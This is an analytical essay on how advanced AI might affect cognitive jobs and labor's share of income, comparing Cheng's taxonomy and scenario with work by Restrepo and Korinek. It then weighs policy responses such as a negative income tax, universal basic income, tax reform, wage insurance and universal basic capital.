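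That has happened in some industries and not in others. *Four Futures for Cognitive Labor* contrasts authors after the invention of printing with farm workers after mechanization. Books became thousands of times cheaper, and demand grew so much that the number of authors soared. Food also became much cheaper to produce, but people can only eat so much, and farm employment shrank. Software may be more like books, since most firms have a long list of programs they would like and can't afford. A fivefold increase would still be large, and the new programs would have to keep needing people at the same reduced rate. Cheng also expects the remaining roles to be mostly senior, with few openings for beginners, but he doesn't explain where the next generation of senior people would come from.

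Cheng's estimates for online therapy are harsher. He suggests that AI might handle 80 to 90 percent of requests at between a fifth and a fiftieth of the price. Human therapists would keep the other 10 to 20 percent, so total requests would have to grow five to ten times for them to have as many as before. He thinks demand for human therapists could still stay high if people strongly value the human element, but that would be a luxury market for the best practitioners.

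### Why labor share can fall while jobs survive

Cheng wrote the taxonomy partly to rebut claims that labor share could fall to zero and that almost no cognitive jobs would remain. He was also arguing against the view, common among economists, that AI will mainly help workers rather than replace them. His categories are a good answer to the claim about jobs, but they don't answer the one about labor share.

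The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo shows why in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any job, with robots where necessary, and that the total supply grows without limit. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or judging court cases, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work stays entirely human because it isn't worth the computing power. This is close to Cheng's picture, and several of the examples are the same.

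But wages have a ceiling. No employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Labor share is then H / (Q + H). The size of the population limits H, and nothing limits Q. If H is 60 and Q is 40, workers receive 60 percent of income. If Q then grows a hundredfold to 4,000, they receive 60 parts in 4,060, or about 1.5 percent, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Leaving some supplementary work to people doesn't change this, since their pay is below the same ceiling.

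A labor share near zero therefore doesn't have to mean poverty. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. The proof fails if people and machines also compete for something like land. Either way, individual workers can do badly. If better algorithms rather than the supply of chips set the pace of automation, Restrepo expects workers' wages to fall suddenly when the last of their tasks becomes automatable.

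Cheng could dispute the assumption that computing power can replace any human work. Restrepo replies that enough of it can make up for a missing "human touch", as with an AI therapist who is always available and never tires. That is plausible for therapy but not for a memoir, which readers value because somebody lived through the events. Even so, labor's share of income would hold up only if people spent a steady fraction of their growing income on work they value because a human does it. If the economy became a hundred times larger and people spent only ten times as much on human art, care and company, labor's share would collapse. Cheng expects human creators to keep a disproportionate part of the revenue in creative industries, but he gives no reason to think that spending on human work as a whole would keep up with economic growth.

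### A second Engels' pause

In October 2025 Cheng posted a draft scenario that describes how the economy might get to this point. Four to six companies dominate frontier AI because nobody else can afford the computing power and talent. Competition among them gives everyone a "personal superintelligence" for close to nothing. The profits go mostly to superstar firms, companies that dominate a sector with very few employees for their revenue. Some are the labs themselves, and others specialize in using AI, for example to run taxis or hospitals. Cheng imagines one to three superstar firms per sector, and 10 to 20 driving most new growth in each major region. A typical AI software firm employs a couple of hundred people and earns billions.

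Other companies then need fewer office workers, so they stop hiring and later cut jobs. Many middle-class workers move into service and manual jobs, where the extra competition pushes wages down. Output grows quickly while most people's pay stagnates. Cheng calls this a second Engels' pause. The first was in the early decades of industrialization in Britain, when output per worker rose but wages barely did. He does not predict an economic collapse.

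One doubtful step in Cheng's argument is from cheap AI to superstar firms. If anyone can rent superhuman AI for almost nothing, a newcomer should be able to copy a dominant firm, and competition should pass the gains to customers as lower prices. Cheng compares this to online retail, where anyone can open a shop but most customers go to the big platforms. The comparison is convincing for taxis or hospitals, where a firm also needs vehicles, permits or patient data, but less convincing for software, where AI would make rival products so cheap to build. Forecasters expect a modest move in his direction. The June 2026 medians on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are for 46 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, to have fewer than 5,000 employees in 2030 and for 56 to do so in 2035, up from a starting count of about 30. Nearly nine in ten of these companies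 would still have at least 5,000 employees.

The weakest step in the argument is that displaced workers crowd into other jobs. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, modeled the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without giving any of them a probability. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent overall and 17.9 percent among cognitive workers, whose wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. But wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. In the model, different kinds of work complement each other, so when AI makes cognitive work cheap, the physical work that goes with it becomes scarce and valuable. For instance, if architects' plans cost almost nothing, demand for builders rises.

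The model may overstate how well manual workers will do. It leaves out advances in robotics, assumes that newcomers to an occupation earn full pay at once, and ignores that unemployed people spend less. But Cheng can't easily use robotics to argue that manual workers will do worse, because his own taxonomy has robots arriving perhaps decades after cognitive AI. Manual workers such as plumbers might do very well for most of that time.

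Even so, the extreme case ends in much the same place as Cheng's scenario. GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Workers' total income can therefore stop growing without any fall in manual wages, if office workers' losses cancel out gains elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues add that in standard models the gains go to workers in the long run, because investors build more machines and drive down the return on them. Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion because in his model machines can eventually do everything that growth depends on.

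Timing is also uncertain. Cheng puts the gap between building these systems and using them widely at "years, not decades". Korinek and colleagues cite census figures showing that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, and they describe its effects on the labor market as relatively muted so far. They point out that this is consistent both with AI never mattering much and with a large change that has only just begun. Investors seem to be betting on the large change. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports an estimate that AI firms' spending plans, if rational, imply an American GDP 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030, though the brief treats the low end as the most useful guide.

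Cheng has another reason not to read much into stable job figures. He cites studies in which up to 90 percent of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession, because firms keep surplus staff until a downturn and then replace them. If he is right, the data from 2026 are weak evidence for or against his scenario, and the next recession will be a better test. If companies recover their output and then rehire the office workers they laid off, the sequence in his scenario will stop well before it affects wages.

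## Redistribution and a new social contract

In Cheng's scenario, AI makes the economy grow while most people's pay stagnates, so a government that wanted everyone to gain would have to redistribute some of the income. The best-known way is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment of the same amount to everyone. In May 2024, while still working on AI regulation, Cheng argued in a personal post, *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI*, that people who want a UBI as protection against automation would do better to support a negative income tax. Under that system, people who earn less than a threshold receive money from the tax office, and the amount falls as they earn more.

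### Two ways to pay the same money

The two policies can give everyone exactly the same income. Take a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a flat tax of 30 percent. Under a UBI, someone who earns $20,000 receives $12,000 and pays $6,000 in tax, a net gain of $6,000. Under the matching negative income tax, the threshold is $40,000, and the government pays 30 percent of the gap between the threshold and a person's earnings. The same person is $20,000 below the threshold and so receives $6,000. Either way,

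net payment = $12,000 − 0.3 × earnings

which reaches zero at $40,000. Someone who earns $60,000 pays a net $6,000 under both systems.

Cheng called a universal basic income and a negative income tax "nearly economically identical", but he preferred the negative income tax because he thought a government could introduce it. Paying $12,000 to each of 330 million Americans would cost $3.96 trillion a year, and the federal budget was $6.1 trillion. (He described this as an increase of about 40 percent, but it is 65 percent.) Abolishing every existing welfare program, including Medicare and Social Security, would not cover the cost. It would also take money from people who are poor, ill or out of work and spread it over everyone else. Cheng estimated that a negative income tax for people earning under about $50,000 would cost only $650 billion, assuming that a third of the population would qualify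 and receive half of the $12,000 on average. Most taxpayers would notice no change, and the existing programs could stay.

The comparison between $3.96 trillion and $650 billion is misleading, though. The first figure counts every payment the government makes, including those it immediately takes back in tax, while the second counts only what people receive on balance. On LessWrong, one reader of *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI* called most of the $4 trillion "essentially fictional". Another imagined a government that raises everyone's taxes by $12,000 and pays everyone $12,000. Its budget would grow by trillions, but nobody would be richer or poorer. The basic income advocate Scott Santens also disputes the supposed saving, in *Negative income tax is not cheaper than universal basic income*. Cheng agreed that the two policies were equivalent in many ways, and said he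 could support people who used "UBI" for the general vision and meant a negative income tax as the policy.

A UBI and a negative income tax differ less in practice than in their totals. Some readers liked a UBI because nobody has to check who qualifies, but one who had analyzed basic income for Switzerland said that the staff costs of ordinary welfare are tiny compared with the payments. Timing probably matters more. A UBI usually arrives every month, whereas a negative income tax payment usually arrives after the tax year ends and depends on the previous year's income. A programmer who lost a well-paid job in January could wait more than a year for help. Cheng recognized the problem and suggested monthly payments in advance, which would require the government to estimate people's incomes and correct its mistakes later.

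Cheng thought the US could get most of the way by changing the Earned Income Tax Credit, which has supplemented the incomes of low-paid workers since 1975. In 2023 it was worth up to $7,430 to a worker with three or more children, but at most $600 to one without any, and people with no earnings got nothing. Cheng wanted to raise the credit for people without children and extend it to the unemployed. He called these changes "relatively minor", but the second would remove the work requirement, which he says American voters care about most. $650 billion is also about 15 percent of the $4.4 trillion in federal revenue he cites, so some people's taxes would still have to rise noticeably.

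Cheng's estimate is also based on the economy of 2024, when most adults who wanted a job had one. A negative income tax costs more as people lose their earnings. If nobody earned anything, it would pay everyone the full $12,000 and cost $3.96 trillion, the same as the UBI. Its lower cost is therefore an advantage only while automation is limited. Cheng planned to cover funding in a second part, on taxing corporations.

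The same feature makes the policy attractive to a government that doesn't know how AI will affect jobs. It costs relatively little if jobs survive and expands automatically if they don't. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, supports Cheng's preference for roughly this reason. It assesses 24 measures under scenarios ranging from mild disruption to the end of paid work, and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax.

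### The bargain that AGI might break

By April 2025 Cheng thought the problem was larger than how to design one benefit. He published *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (2025) as the introduction to a series of essays by economists, policy researchers and philosophers. The listed contributors included Anton Korinek, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Cheng used "social contract" to mean the bargain in which people work and pay taxes and in return receive income, security and a stake in the economy.

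Cheng starts from the fact that most people get their income by selling their labor. Earlier technology mostly made workers more productive, so employers still needed them. AGI could replace workers across many occupations at once, which would leave them with few good jobs to move into. More of the economy's income would go to the owners of capital. Governments would lose revenue because they rely on taxing wages. Cheng therefore concludes that taxes, welfare and the rules about who owns what would all have to change.

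Cheng gives income and payroll taxes as 84 percent of US federal revenue and corporate taxes as 9 percent. These figures overstate how much revenue depends on wages, because Americans also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of many private businesses. Labor's share of income can also fall without total wages falling. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total wages barely change.

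Suppose the government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 15 percent. If the economy's output is 100 and workers receive 60, the government collects 18 from wages and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher, at 132, and workers still receive about 60. The government then collects 18 from wages and about 11 from capital, or 29 in total. Revenue rises by a fifth but falls from 24 to 22 percent of output. That would be awkward if many more people needed benefits, but it would not be the "collapse of the tax base" Cheng warns about. For revenue to collapse, total wages would have to fall a long way, or the owners of capital would have to avoid most of their taxes. Tax avoidance seems at least as likely as a large fall in wages, since profits are easier to move abroad than workers.

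A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Cheng's description of the bargain as "centuries-old". The reader pointed out that slavery was legal in parts of the US until the 1860s, that many other workers were indentured servants, and that Ford used violence against union organizers well into the twentieth century. Cheng replied that he had "zero disagreements" and that the real history was far more complicated, ugly and violent than his summary.

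The economic argument still holds despite this concession, because it requires only that most people now depend on wages, however recently that became a decent arrangement. The history matters more for how a new bargain would come about. Cheng writes that societies will need better proposals and then a broad consensus, probably after an economic shock, and that powerful interests will resist. If workers won the old bargain partly by organizing and refusing to work, better proposals may not be enough for people whose work nobody needs.

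In a January 2026 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI*, Cheng argued that workers who lose their economic leverage also lose political power. For example, a strike by dockworkers costs a port income, which gives its owners a reason to negotiate, but they can ignore the strike if machines load the ships.

This is plausible, but it leaves out elections. People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and a large majority without work could vote itself generous benefits. The danger is that a government or a few very rich owners would stop respecting the vote once they no longer depended on the voters' work or taxes. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers,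 and because city life and literacy made it easier for those workers to organize. But they point out that nearly every rich country pays large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labor is not considered very valuable.

Pensioners are only a partly reassuring example. They keep an income after their own labor stops being useful, but workers' taxes fund their pensions, and most workers have a personal reason to support pensions because they expect to grow old. The example therefore doesn't show that people could keep an income in a society where hardly anyone's labor is useful.

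### A roadmap in three phases

Cheng turned these concerns into a sequence of policies with Jacob Schaal, an economist at King's College London who co-edits the Windfall Trust's newsletter. In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (June 2026), they try to reconcile the view that AI will resemble earlier technologies with the view that it will displace most workers. They think the first will be right for some years and the second later on.

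Cheng and Schaal say they are outlining commonly discussed solutions, so they don't necessarily recommend every policy in the roadmap. Their wording gives some idea of which ones they favor.

| Phase | Expected problem | What they favor | What they mainly list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | Sudden job losses in some occupations | Better labor data and payment systems; help with finding and keeping jobs, especially wage insurance | Retraining, flexible unemployment benefits, job guarantees |
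| Medium term | Dominant AI firms, strained tax systems, gaps between countries | Tax reform that combines several kinds of tax | Publicly owned AI models, subsidies for human work, stronger unions |
| Long term | Work is no longer a reliable source of income | Wider ownership of capital, though tentatively | Sovereign wealth funds, free basic services |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Cheng and Schaal cite an American program that raised participants' chances of employment by an estimated 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. They are less confident about retraining, because nobody knows which industries people should train for.

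Their other main example is Germany's *Kurzarbeit*. When a firm cuts its employees' hours, the state replaces part of their lost pay so that the firm doesn't dismiss them. Cheng and Schaal credit it with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. But German factories mostly needed the same workers again once orders returned. If an AI system has permanently taken over a claims department's work, a similar subsidy would only delay the dismissals.

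For the medium term, Cheng and Schaal describe three taxes that could make up for lost wage taxes. A consumption tax collects money when people spend it, whether they earned it from work or from shares. Its weakness is that the very rich spend only a small part of their income. A progressive corporate tax would charge the most profitable multinationals a higher rate, but countries would have to coordinate to stop firms from moving their profits. A token tax would charge AI companies for the text and other data their models process. It would tax the new income at its source, but it would also encourage customers to use models from countries without the tax. Cheng and Schaal think any one of these might not be enough and that governments would probably need a combination.

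They also mention paying employers to keep people in work that benefits others, such as teaching and caring for the elderly. Their example is a South Korean program that employed roughly 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. In the long term, governments might provide health care, child care and education whether or not people have jobs, as Britain's National Health Service does for health care.

The order of the phases is a problem if Cheng is right that workers lose political power as they lose economic leverage, because the most ambitious redistribution comes last, when its beneficiaries are least able to demand it. Cheng and Schaal partly answer this by saying that each phase builds the institutions for the next, and that social safety nets today may give workers more bargaining power later. They also cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who think experiments with capital ownership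 should begin now because even an ambitious program would take decades. This is a good argument for moving capital ownership into the first phase.

Anthropic's proposal ties its later measures to the unemployment rate. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, it would start capital accounts and wage insurance now, expand unemployment insurance if joblessness reached the level of a recession, and introduce UBI-style payments and new taxes only if unemployment became unprecedented. This is more practical than tying measures to phases whose dates nobody knows. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, and it wouldn't reflect the stagnating pay that Cheng worries about most.

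Cheng and Schaal's firmest recommendation is that each country assess its own exposure and test its plans against several possible futures. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of proposals that governments could use for this. RAND has taken a similar approach with games about economic disruption from AI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws together 26 of these games and lists the preparations that participants thought necessary before a crisis. Such exercises can reveal that a government has no way to pay millions of people quickly, but finding out whether wage insurance would work better than retraining requires trials with real workers.

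### Whether capital lasts longer than cash

Universal basic capital gives every citizen a stake in productive assets, such as shares in AI companies or an index fund. Cheng and Schaal prefer capital to cash mainly because they argue that a UBI needs "perpetual political will", whereas shares create "durable property rights that compound over time". This difference matters a great deal if future governments have little interest in supporting people who don't work.

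Trammell and Ho compare the options by how much control over capital each gives citizens. A UBI gives them very little, since they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate the companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares for the public, so it can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives citizens the votes and dividends directly. In the most extreme option, Trammell and Ho imagine that each citizen could physically shut down a piece of valuable equipment. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks, but it would restore something like the power to strike.

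Their comparison partly supports Cheng and Schaal. A government can let inflation erode a cash benefit without doing anything that voters notice, while confiscating everyone's shares would be hard to hide. But owners still need courts to enforce their rights, and a hostile government could tax the dividends heavily. Universal basic capital also needs continuing political support, because each new generation needs its own shares.

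Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy it with their UBI. One answer is that many people would save too little. But those people could also sell their shares and spend the money, so the government would probably have to restrict sales, which would make the shares less fully their property. A better answer is that widespread ownership protects everyone from a small group with overwhelming wealth. Individuals have little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how to spend their own money.

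*Economic Policy for AGI* by Jacobs and Imas (2026), an essay with the same title as the DeepMind paper, also evaluates policies separately for people's welfare and for their agency. The distinction is useful here because a negative income tax can keep people out of poverty without giving them any control over the companies that produce the wealth, while a small shareholding gives them a little control but almost no income.

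Payments under the 2026 proposals would be small. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a plan, associated with President Trump and OpenAI, in which AI companies would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Industry sources estimated the donation at between 1 and 5 percent. OpenAI was worth $850 billion at the time, so 5 percent would be worth about $129 for each American. At a 4 percent annual return, that would pay about $5 a year. Paying each person $12,000 a year at the same return would take $300,000 in capital per person, or $99 trillion for the whole country. Donations from every AI company would raise the $5 somewhat, and AI companies may become far more valuable. Even so, people who lose their jobs in the next decade would need another source of cash.

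Ownership may have more to offer countries that have no leading AI companies. In 2024 Cheng limited his analysis to the US because he saw no political path to global redistribution, and a LessWrong reader replied that the richest country was a bad place to start. The Windfall Trust began with a wider aim, which the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes as a social safety net for the whole world. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system. Cheng and Schaal concentrate on national plans and mention dividends for all humans only as something people may eventually call for. Kenya can't easily tax the profits of a company in California, but it would receive dividends if it owned shares in the company. It would first need the money to buy them. Norway built its fund with oil revenue, and most countries have nothing comparable to invest.
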